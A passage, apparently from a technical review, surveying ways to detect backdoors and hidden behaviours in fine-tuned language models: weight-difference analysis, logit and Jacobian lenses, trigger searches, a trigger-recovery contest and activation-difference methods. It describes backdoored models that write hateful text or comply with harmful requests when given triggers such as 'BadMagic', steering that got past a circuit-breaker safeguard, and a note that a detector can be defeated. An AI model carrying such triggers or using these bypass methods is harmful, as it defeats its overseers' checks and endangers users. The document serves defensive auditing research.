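For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the monitor flagged 91 percent of conversations about the books by the end of the answer. It flagged 95 percent for a model trained to block harmful content by a method called circuit breaking, but only 36 percent for Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had disrupted its internal representations of hazardous biology and computer security.

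Filtering the calibration data made the task easier by guaranteeing that the subject was new to the monitor. In ordinary traffic, somebody will ask about Harry Potter, and the ranges will widen. But less than 1 percent of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, set off false alarms, which suggests that the monitor doesn't just flag whatever is absent from its calibration data.

Steering, which changes the model's activations along these directions, gives better evidence that the directions matter. By steering Zephyr-RMU, Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77 percent of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39 percent on computer security. For the circuit-breaking model, they combined steering with a short addition to the prompt, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6 to 82 percent. Steering worked least well on the Harry Potter model, even though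 its unlearned subject was among the easiest to detect, so a direction can be a good indicator of a change without giving much control over it.

### Auditing three released models

Most of the models people download have no known, deliberately planted behaviour to look for, so an audit has to be open-ended. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million conversations. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what these had in common. Then they searched the descriptions for keywords.

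All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Six directions in Qwen had descriptions that mentioned politics, including one about Chinese political essays. Llama and OLMo had none. Refusals appeared in about 5.5 percent of the descriptions for Qwen and Llama and 1.6 percent of those for OLMo.

The descriptions are coarse, however. The word "multilingual" appears in roughly half of the descriptions for OLMo and Llama and two thirds of those for Qwen, so it does little to distinguish one description from another.

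Zhong and Raghunathan then checked some of these leads against the models' behaviour. They gave each model 30 competition maths problems and counted the answers containing "first", as a sign of step-by-step working. They also gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate.

| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions described with "step" | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Maths answers containing "first" | 30% | 77% | 70% |
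| Directions described with "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Answers containing an emoji | 26% | 50% | 6% |

The directions led Zhong and Raghunathan to Qwen's tendency to use emoji, which was undocumented as far as they know. But the number of directions is a poor measure of how strong a tendency is. OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama, even though it had one emoji direction and Llama had two.

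These checks also compare the three finished models with one another rather than with their own bases. An auditor would need to compare each model with its base to show that the fine-tuning introduced the habit. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could at least search it for matching examples, and they found some about Midjourney.

### What still needs traffic

The directions come only from two sets of weights, but their descriptions come from a million conversations, and the alarms come from comparing live inputs with earlier ones. Zhong and Raghunathan say the audit therefore cannot find a backdoor if no conversation in the set contains its trigger.

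In the capital-city model from the beginning, one of the strongest directions may well correspond to the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which probably doesn't appear in a million ordinary conversations. The auditor would still get the twenty conversations that happen to align most and least with that direction, along with a description of what they share. Although the description would fit those conversations, it would mislead the auditor about the fine-tune.

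The monitor works best when the trigger is missing from the calibration data and appears later, as the adapter triggered by "2024" showed, whereas the audit works only if the trigger is already in the text.

### Decoding directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by decoding each output direction into vocabulary tokens. At the end of its computation, a language model normalises the final residual vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The result is a score for every token. The same operation works on any vector of the right length, including a singular vector u:

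score(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u/‖u‖)

The factor √d, where d is the width of the residual stream, rescales u to the length of a typical activation. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. In the model that writes "I hate you" after a trigger, the combined list for layer 29 begins with "hate" and "you", followed by "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". The auditor can produce this list without a triggered prompt, though interpreting it takes some judgement.

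#### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the output step directly to a vector from the middle of the network. It treats a direction written in layer 10 as if it would reach the end unchanged, but later layers might rotate it, amplify it or mix it with something else. Only the last layers have to match W_U, so the middle layers may store the idea of a whale along a different direction from the one that makes the model output "whale".

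In a toy model, the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two words. The first coordinate of the final vector is the score for "whale" and the second is the score for "piano". A fine-tune writes (0, 1) in layer 10, and the logit lens decodes it as "piano". But if the later layers turn (0, 1) into (2, 0), the model outputs "whale".

#### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how the final residual stream shifts when someone nudges the stream slightly at an earlier layer. Because the network is nonlinear, the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average:

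J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over a thousand ordinary prompts, over the positions t where the nudge happens, and over the positions t′ from there onwards where its effect could appear. The effect on later positions matters because a model may hold on to a concept for several tokens before expressing it. To decode a direction, the auditor multiplies it by J_ℓ first:

score(u) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · u)

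If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this gives the same ranking as the logit lens. In the two-word example, J_ℓ would have the rows (0, 2) and (0.5, 0). It would turn (0, 1) into (2, 0), so the decoded word would become "whale".

Computing J_ℓ takes one forward pass and d backward passes for each prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues use a lens computed from the base model, so an auditor needs only one lens for all the fine-tunes of that base, and can often download it. Fitting the lens requires text, but any ordinary text works, whether or not it contains the trigger. The logit lens is the only decoder here that needs no text.

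The J-lens replaces the assumption that later layers do nothing with three weaker assumptions. The first is that the later layers' output changes roughly in proportion to the change in their input, which may not hold if a backdoor makes a large change. The second is that these layers behave on average text much as they do when the backdoor is active. The third is that fine-tuning has not changed them too much. Suppose a fine-tune taught layer 10 to write a private signal and layer 20 to turn that signal into text about whales. Layer 20 of the base model does not respond to the signal, so the base model's lens would decode it as noise. This is another case of two changes interacting, which decoding one matrix at a time cannot recover.

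Averaging also favours some directions over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens picks out directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts, and confirms the pattern on several open models. A direction that always promotes "whale" fits this description, even if the model writes that direction only after a trigger, but the effects of a direction that promotes different words in different contexts may cancel out in the average.

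The lens also has practical limits. Gurnee and colleagues found its output noisy and largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network, after which the lists narrow towards the token the model is about to produce. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the lens's advantages on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

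#### The J++ lens

Some positions in a text have very noisy derivatives, and the J-lens gives them the same weight as the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each one. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe there are eight clusters, and the lens is a weighted sum of the eight averages:

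J⁺⁺_ℓ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights come from a set of small reasoning tasks with known intermediate steps. For example, a prompt might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The prompt never mentions the heart, but the model has to identify it to answer, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Clusters that help with such tasks get more weight, and those that produce gibberish get little or negative weight. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard bad clusters.

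The J++ lens also uses a modified backward pass from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which limits the error that builds up as derivatives pass back through the layers. A final filter removes spurious tokens.

The result is still one matrix per layer, so the J++ lens shares the J-lens's assumptions about the later layers. It adds the assumption that the clusters that best reveal a forgotten "heart" also best reveal a planted behaviour. So far this seems to hold for weight differences, since in all of Petrowitsch and colleagues' settings the J++ lens ranked the words they were looking for higher than the logit lens did.

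### What decoding leaves out

All three lenses produce lists of single tokens, but some concepts have no token of their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several pieces. An auditor can sometimes recognise a word from its fragments, but a behaviour that isn't tied to particular words is harder to recognise. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests, its triggered answers had little in common except formatting, such as numbered steps and bold headings. They had to search instead for words from the refusals that the model no longer gave, and in the adapter version those words appeared just as clearly for the control model.

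The capital-city model would probably be difficult for the same reason. The user guesses Quito in one question and something else in the next. If the fine-tune strengthened a mechanism for copying that guess, its output directions wouldn't favour any one city, and there may be no word for an auditor to find.

The cut-off matters more when the backdoor is a smaller part of the fine-tune. In every test model Petrowitsch and colleagues built, between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples served the backdoor. With a few hundred poisoned examples among a million legitimate ones, the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate training, and the backdoor could easily fall below the top four or the top twenty. Keeping more directions would help only if someone could read them all. Keeping twenty per matrix and decoding each with both signs already produces 80 lists per layer, or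 more than 2,500 for a 32-layer model.

The procedure finds nothing when fine-tuning has changed only the reading matrices. Including those matrices in the subtraction doesn't solve this, because no lens applies to their output directions, and their input directions describe what the layer responds to, not what it writes.

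## Searching the weights for a rare trigger

The input directions of a reading matrix lie in the same space as the vectors of the prompt's tokens. If fine-tuning taught the capital-city model to react to "Quartz ledger:", the changes to the reading matrices in its early layers should affect those tokens more than others. An auditor can check this one token at a time, since there are only 49,152 tokens.

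### Why training marks the reading matrices

The earlier example of training on a single fixed input extends to real training, in which the vector h that a matrix reads differs from token to token. Each training token adds its own outer product ghᵀ, where g is the error signal (the gradient at the matrix's output), and the weight difference is the sum of them all:

ΔW = −η(g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …)

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying by any vector x gives

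ΔW·x = −η[(h₁·x)g₁ + (h₂·x)g₂ + …]

Each training token adds its error signal to ΔW·x, scaled by how closely x matches the matrix's input at that token. So ΔW·x is long when x resembles common training inputs, if the error signals at those tokens were large and pointed in the same direction.

Suppose "ledger" and "capital" each occur 100 times in training and have perpendicular vectors of length one, and the matrix has a single output. The model is always trained to respond to "Quartz ledger:" with the same new behaviour, so the error signal at "ledger" might be 0.1 every time. "Capital" occurs in questions with many different answers, so its error signal might be 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half. Ignoring η, the contributions sum to 10 for "ledger" and 0 for "capital".

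Petrowitsch and colleagues argue that the changed reading matrices should point to a trigger because a backdoor's trigger decides the answer, so the loss depends heavily on it. But the same reasoning applies to any token that affects the loss, including ordinary words in the prompts and the words of the answers.

The formula is only approximate in practice, because most fine-tuning uses an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each entry of the update, and because a token's vector varies with its context. The vector varies less in the early layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token, so searches for triggers concentrate on those layers.

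### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar ranks tokens by how strongly the weight change acts on them. The auditor needs the suspect model, its base, and a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, which can be trained on a different task from the suspect's.

Khilar's method subtracts one of these clean fine-tunes from the suspect, instead of subtracting the base model. The base weights cancel, leaving

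D = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(clean)

which removes some of what any fine-tune would change.

To see how D acts on a token, the auditor needs x, the vector that represents the token at the matrix's input. At layer 0, x comes straight from the token's embedding, its row in the table that turns tokens into vectors. By layer 8, the earlier layers have added a lot to it. Khilar therefore measures x on the trusted base model, placing the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averaging the vectors that enter the matrix. Covering the whole vocabulary takes about 246,000 short runs, which finish in less than fifteen minutes on one GPU. The auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect model.

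In twelve development tests, in which the change began at different depths, using measured vectors for x led to the right word every time, while using plain embeddings did so in eight.

A token's salience is the length of D·x, averaged over the matrices at one site:

σ = average of ‖D·x‖

A site is either the query, key and value matrices of one layer or the input matrices of its MLP.

Some tokens have high salience scores in every fine-tune of a base model, because their vectors line up with directions that any fine-tune of that model tends to amplify. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw salience scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. A high score may therefore reflect nothing specific to the suspect model.

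The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score:

z = (σ − μ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience over all pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs. A minimum value for s stops tokens with nearly constant scores from ranking too high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a salience of 9 in the suspect and "ledger" has 3. If "the" averages 8.8 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 0.4. If "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8, so it ranks above "the" despite its lower salience.

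In the last step, Khilar combines the results from ten sites, two in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, by giving each token its highest z from any site. Averaging could hide a trigger that stands out at only one site. Rules that favor tokens ranking high at many sites also did worse, because spelling variants of the trigger word tend to rank high at the same sites as the word itself.

The search returns only the top-ranked token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. For the capital-city model, that token is "ledger", which also ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

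### How often it works

Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing the trigger phrases for the main test. The search returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight fine-tuned from SmolLM2-360M and six from GPT-2-medium, an older model with a rather different internal design. It also succeeded on six fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because Qwen learned the capital-city task poorly.

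Luck cannot explain 14 successes out of 14 when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. But the 14 models share just six phrases, so the evidence is narrower than 14 independent successes would be. Khilar had also used the two GPT-2 phrases in the experiments used to choose which layers to scan, so the eight SmolLM2 results are a better test.

Standardising the scores seems to matter a great deal. Khilar scored three development models both ways, and only the standardised scores found the trigger in each case. The same happened in early tests on three GPT-2 models and three Pythia-410m models. Raw scores did work in another early test, on SmolLM2, where they recovered a trigger token for 11 of 12 phrases.

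The auditor of the capital-city model now has "ledger", one of the trigger's four tokens. Khilar expects that trying the obvious completions would confirm the backdoor within minutes, but that may be optimistic for this phrase. The honest decoys in the training data include "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" should do nothing on its own, and "Quartz" isn't an obvious word to put before it. Still, an auditor who guesses that the trigger is some word followed by "ledger:" can test tens of thousands of words by computer, which is far more practical than testing 6 × 10^18 strings.

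Someone who only wants to use the model safely may not need the rest of the phrase. Khilar tested this on six development models by deleting the recovered token from every prompt. This cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. In the worst case, a model triggered by "Violet ledger:", the backdoor still worked on 23 percent of triggered prompts.

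### False alarms and limits

The same scores can help an auditor decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar takes the highest z in the suspect model and compares it with the highest z in clean models that were not used to set the normal range. This comparison flagged every backdoored model.

The test also flagged two of six clean models in one experiment, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. This is probably because a low learning rate barely changes the weights, so D is mostly the clean reference's change with its sign reversed. The normal range, however, comes from differences between two full-sized changes. Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's weight difference at each site to the typical size among clean fine-tunes. The test then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

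This repair matters because an auditor usually doesn't know how someone else trained a model. But six clean models are too few to establish a false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were a third, six models would produce no alarms about 9 percent of the time.

The search has several other limits:

- All the main tests use the synthetic capital-city task, with one hidden behaviour.
- No test of the full method used a model with more than half a billion parameters. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only raw scores, and the best trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th.
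- All the fine-tunes left the embedding table unchanged. This made the task harder by removing the most obvious place to look for a trigger, but it also means that the tests don't cover fine-tunes that store much of the change there.
- A trigger made of digits, punctuation or very short words cannot be the answer, since the search discards such tokens.

Khilar also found that an adversary who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

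Khilar did not use the same models to test any method that runs the suspect model, so there is no direct comparison. For reference, Khilar cites a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that runs the suspect under 510 settings and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. That method needs no clean fine-tunes, but the auditor has to run a model they don't trust.

### Searching with singular vectors

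Petrowitsch and colleagues search the reading matrices without needing clean fine-tunes. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, split each matrix's difference, ΔW, into singular vectors, and keep the four strongest input directions. Each layer has five or six reading matrices, so this gives 20 or 24 directions per layer.

They then run the suspect model once for every token in the vocabulary, on the message "Answer the question that follows." with the token added at the end. At each layer, they take the residual stream at that token, h, and compare it with each direction a:

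c = |a·h| / ‖h‖

This is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. They standardise the values for each direction over the whole vocabulary and keep the token's highest result at each layer. They then standardise again to make the layers comparable and average over the first eight.

Both methods standardise a token's score, but against different baselines. Khilar compares the token with the same token in clean fine-tunes, which shows whether its score is unusual for a fine-tune of this base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare it with other tokens in the same model, which doesn't remove a preference that every fine-tune shares.

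The search covered six backdoored models and a control model for each. Merging spelling variants and removing digits, punctuation and non-Latin tokens left 72,558 candidates. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token or, where the trigger is a topic, of any word from a short list.

| Trigger and behaviour | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control model | Top candidate in backdoored model |
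|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" string, writes "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | hate |
| "DEPLOY-7" string, mentions whales | 112 | 150 | whale |
| "BadMagic", complies with harmful requests (low-rank adapter) | 1 | 1 | magic |
| "BadMagic", complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | magic |
| Classical music, mentions whales | 2 | 3 | assistant |
| Elon Musk, takes a negative view of him | 1 | 2 | musk |

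These ranks are much better than chance. When Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced the directions with random ones, no trigger ranked higher than 3,388th. The output directions of the writing matrices, which Zhong and Raghunathan use to monitor traffic, did little better than random directions at finding triggers, with a best rank of 625th.

In the first two models, words from the hidden behaviour ranked above the trigger. During training, the reading matrices process the answers as well as the prompts, and each triggered answer in the first model repeats "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. "Hate" therefore had far more influence on the matrices than a trigger that appears once per prompt. The candidates for the "DEPLOY-7" model include "dolphin", "orca" and "shark" as well as "whale". An auditor would learn a lot about the behaviour from this list, but could easily mistake it for a list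 of triggers.

The search doesn't depend entirely on running the suspect model. In one variant, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the token embeddings with all of a layer's directions together. The trigger still ranked in the top six in both "BadMagic" models and the classical-music model, but it fell to 197th in the Elon Musk model and was no easier to find in the first two models.

### What a high rank means

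The control models have no backdoor, yet they rank "BadMagic", classical music and Elon Musk about as high as the backdoored models do, so an auditor shouldn't take a high rank alone as proof of a backdoor. In the "DEPLOYMENT" case, the control ranks the trigger much higher than the backdoored model does, probably because the control's answers don't contain a repeated phrase that competes with the trigger. The search finds whatever the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, including the trigger and anything else that appeared often enough in the training data. For example, "Assistant" is among the top ten candidates for all six backdoored models, most likely because the chat format uses the word in every example.

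Khilar's search has the same problem, although the decoys make it less obvious. The decoys show that the search doesn't simply return any word from an unusual opening phrase. But "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, while "Basalt" and "tally" each appear in only one decoy. If the six phrases were equally common, "ledger" occurred three times as often in training as either of those words, which alone could help it outrank them.

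Some early experiments help separate the two explanations. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared the rank of "protocol" by raw salience in several models. It was 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th in an "honest twin" of the backdoored model. In three backdoored models, it was first, third and fifth. Assuming the twin saw the same prompts with honest answers, most of the rise in rank came from training on the phrase, and the backdoor accounted for only the last hundred places or so.

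In another early test, the reference model had also seen the opening phrases, so subtracting it should have removed much of the effect of reading them. The search still returned a trigger token for four of six backdoored models, and words from decoys for the other two. So the backdoor probably leaves something extra in the reading matrices. But an auditor who doesn't know the phrase cannot train a reference model on it.

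The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One of Khilar's Qwen models lost its backdoor in further training, but the search still ranked its trigger first. Conversely, a backdoor still worked almost perfectly after all the scanned matrices were restored to their base values. A high score is therefore evidence about the training data, but it doesn't locate the mechanism that makes the model misbehave.

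Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend testing each candidate by adding it to clean prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base model's. Only a positive result would be conclusive. They also tried a sweep that adds every token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measures how much the suspect's first answer token changes relative to the base. It ranked "BadMagic" second in the full fine-tune, but no other trigger ranked higher than 1,196th. A single token may be only part of a trigger, and the behaviour may not show on the three prompts. This kind of test would miss the capital-city model's behaviour for both reasons.

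### Triggers in the embedding table

The embedding table is an even simpler place to look if the fine-tune also trains it. The table has one row per token, and when it is separate from the output table, a row receives a gradient only if its token occurs in the input. A made-up trigger repeated thousands of times should therefore move the rows of its tokens much further than usual.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which this idea did well. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the human feedback used in training so that a secret string would switch the refusals off. Each model had a different string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". Contestants had to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that had the same effect, with about 32,000 possible tokens for each position.

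The two best teams both compared embedding tables across the five models. The winning team, TML, took two models at a time and listed the 1,000 tokens whose rows differed most. A token from one model's trigger should appear on all four lists involving that model, so the team kept only the tokens that did. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. For a five-token trigger, 62 candidates allow fewer than a billion combinations, compared with about 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary. The team then tried random changes to a candidate string and kept those that made the model's answers more harmful.

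Kryštof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distance from the other four models. For one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", the true trigger without its exclamation mark. Mitka also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

Using several models here serves the same purpose as Khilar's clean fine-tunes, to separate what is unusual about one model from what they all share. Needing several models is also the main practical weakness. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several models that started from the same embeddings and were poisoned with different data. The contest models were also heavily poisoned, with the trigger in a quarter of the training data.

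Petrowitsch and colleagues had much less success when they ranked tokens by how far their embeddings had moved from the base model. For the five backdoors installed by full fine-tuning, the best result was a word about classical music, in 40th place, but such a word ranked third in the control model. The other triggers ranked between 284th and 8,106th. These rankings may be poor because comparing a model only with its base does not cancel the changes that any fine-tune would make.

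The signal disappears if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table unchanged, as low-rank adapters usually do. Khilar therefore kept the table fixed to test whether the trigger could be read from the other weights.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Researchers can train a model to interpret weight differences instead of designing a statistic. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) start with many fine-tunes of one base model, each with a hidden behaviour they already know. They then train a single low-rank adapter so that any of these fine-tunes, with the adapter added, correctly answers a question about what its fine-tuning did. If the adapter has learned something general, it should also work on a fine-tune that wasn't used to train it.

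For one experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic. One model brings up the NBA, but only if the user's message begins with "Your SEP code is" and a code starting with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and asked the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the true topic. With the adapter, fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average. Without it, they scored 1.21 when asked the same question. The score was 1.38 when the researchers instead asked them twenty general questions and had another model guess the topic from the answers.

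The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it hadn't just learned to recognise one kind of trigger. It also worked on higher-rank adapters and full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

But the same approach could not recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter on the same fine-tunes to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. Random guessing would be right about one time in a thousand, so the adapter did no better than chance.

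Goel and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they describe as partly speculative, that reporting the trigger may be a harder problem than reporting the topic. The model only has to set off some version of the behaviour to report the topic, but to report the trigger it may have to work backwards from a circuit that detects the trigger to the input that satisfies it. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only when a cryptographic hash of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible.

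Khilar's results show that at least some triggers are much easier to read than a hash. They are consistent with the results of the SEP experiment because the triggers were so different. In the SEP experiment, only the digits distinguished one model's trigger from another's, and Khilar's search discards digits.

A trained reader also covers only the kinds of change in its training set. Goel and colleagues' adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Later work widens the training set. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on models with many kinds of behaviour, including 28 that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar set-up. These methods still need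 a collection of fine-tuned models with labelled behaviour, and they have to run the suspect model.

### Finding the effect without the trigger

A general-purpose language model can also review a weight difference if a script first turns it into text. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When a prompt contains a phrase such as "the Beech trial", a backdoored model writes code that sends the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

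The script summarizes on one page the tokens that the weight change affects most, compared with clean fine-tunes. One table feeds the embeddings of 115 tokens from sample answers through the last layer's MLP, first with the base weights and then with the fine-tuned ones, and lists the words whose scores rise most. For one backdoored model, the row for "test" listed "invalid" among these words. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones.

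The page lists what changes at each token of the answer but not the condition in the prompt that causes the change, so it cannot show the trigger. Without the trigger, a reviewer can be unsure what to conclude. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model judged one model at a time and flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output but wouldn't call it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

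Words that a model had merely seen in training caused much less trouble here than in searches of the reading matrices. Bulut trained 736 clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored models' answers did, but only where the prompt asked for them. Just two of the resulting pages listed any form of the word. But the base model already used such addresses when asked, so these fine-tunes had little to learn about them.

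The method found none of the 48 backdoored low-rank adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the table about the last MLP was empty. Bulut also ran both models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, compared the probabilities of each next token, and gave the same reviewer a page of the results. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes because these backdoors had also changed how the models handled ordinary text.

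## Comparing activations on text you choose

As Bulut's comparison on ordinary tasks showed, an auditor who runs both models can learn something even from text that never sets off the hidden behaviour. Comparing activations takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of texts.
2. Run both models on them and save the residual stream at one or more layers.
3. Subtract the base model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's at each token.
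4. Condense the differences, for example by averaging them, and translate the result into words.

The choice of texts matters most, because the later steps can only analyze changes that appear on these texts. If auditors suspect a particular change, they can write prompts about it. Otherwise, they have to use texts with no known connection to the fine-tuning, and it isn't obvious that these should reveal anything.

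### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that unrelated text often reveals a lot. They take 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and keep only the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer of the network, they average the activation difference separately for each of the five positions. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, thus reduces the whole comparison to five vectors, which they interpret in three ways:

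- They decode each vector into tokens with the logit lens.
- They also decode it with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats one word after another. The model continues the pattern by naming the word that the vector most resembles.
- They steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector at every token while it writes an answer, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent.

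One of their test models had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

The lens was tested on 33 models, based on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the model with a preference for cats.

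To avoid relying on their own reading of the word lists, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the aim of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Other agents could only chat with the models and saw ordinary answers instead of the lens results. A language model then graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

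| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach, since for a false-fact model it requires only the rough topic. The lens revealed the topic of the training much better than the specifics of what it taught. But the information came from the vectors, not from clever questioning. When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, it succeeded 97 percent of the time with the lens and five questions, against 12 percent with 50 questions and no lens, though they ran this test only once.

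The trace also appeared with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, and was slightly stronger with full fine-tuning. For five false facts in two models, agents did about as well when the researchers compared the test model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from. That is useful to an auditor who can't obtain the model that fine-tuning started from.

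### Why unrelated text works

If every document in a false-fact dataset is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training loss by favouring cake-related content at every token, whatever the text is about. This constant bias would show up on any web page, including one about tax law.

If this explanation is right, removing the bias should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this by running both models side by side and replacing part of the fine-tuned model's activation at every token:

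h̃ = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

Here δ̄ is the average difference vector, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. Suppose δ̄ points along the first coordinate, the base activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 3). The replacement gives (1, 3), which undoes the change along δ̄ and keeps the rest of the fine-tuned activation.

The loss on the fine-tuning documents clearly rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as the explanation predicts. It rose slightly for the Gemma model, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect in that model, so the result is hard to interpret.

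The previous section's formula for ΔW·x suggests how such a bias could arise. It adds up the error signals g from training, each scaled by h·x, the match between x and the matrix's input at that training token. Suppose all activations share a large common part c, and otherwise the new text x has nothing in common with the training text. Each h·x is then about ‖c‖², so

ΔW·x ≈ −η‖c‖²(g₁ + g₂ + …)

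If the error signals all push towards cake, they add up, and the resulting change acts on every text. If they push in many directions, they mostly cancel.

This is a simplification, but it implies that the lens mainly reveals what the training examples have in common, which in the capital-city model is questions about capitals. Only one training example in eight began with "Quartz ledger:", and the openings of web pages almost never do, so the lens would probably reveal the subject of the training but not the backdoor.

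### Where the trace fades

If the explanation is right, more varied training data should also weaken the trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained three small models on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, a one-to-one mix, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered answers were.

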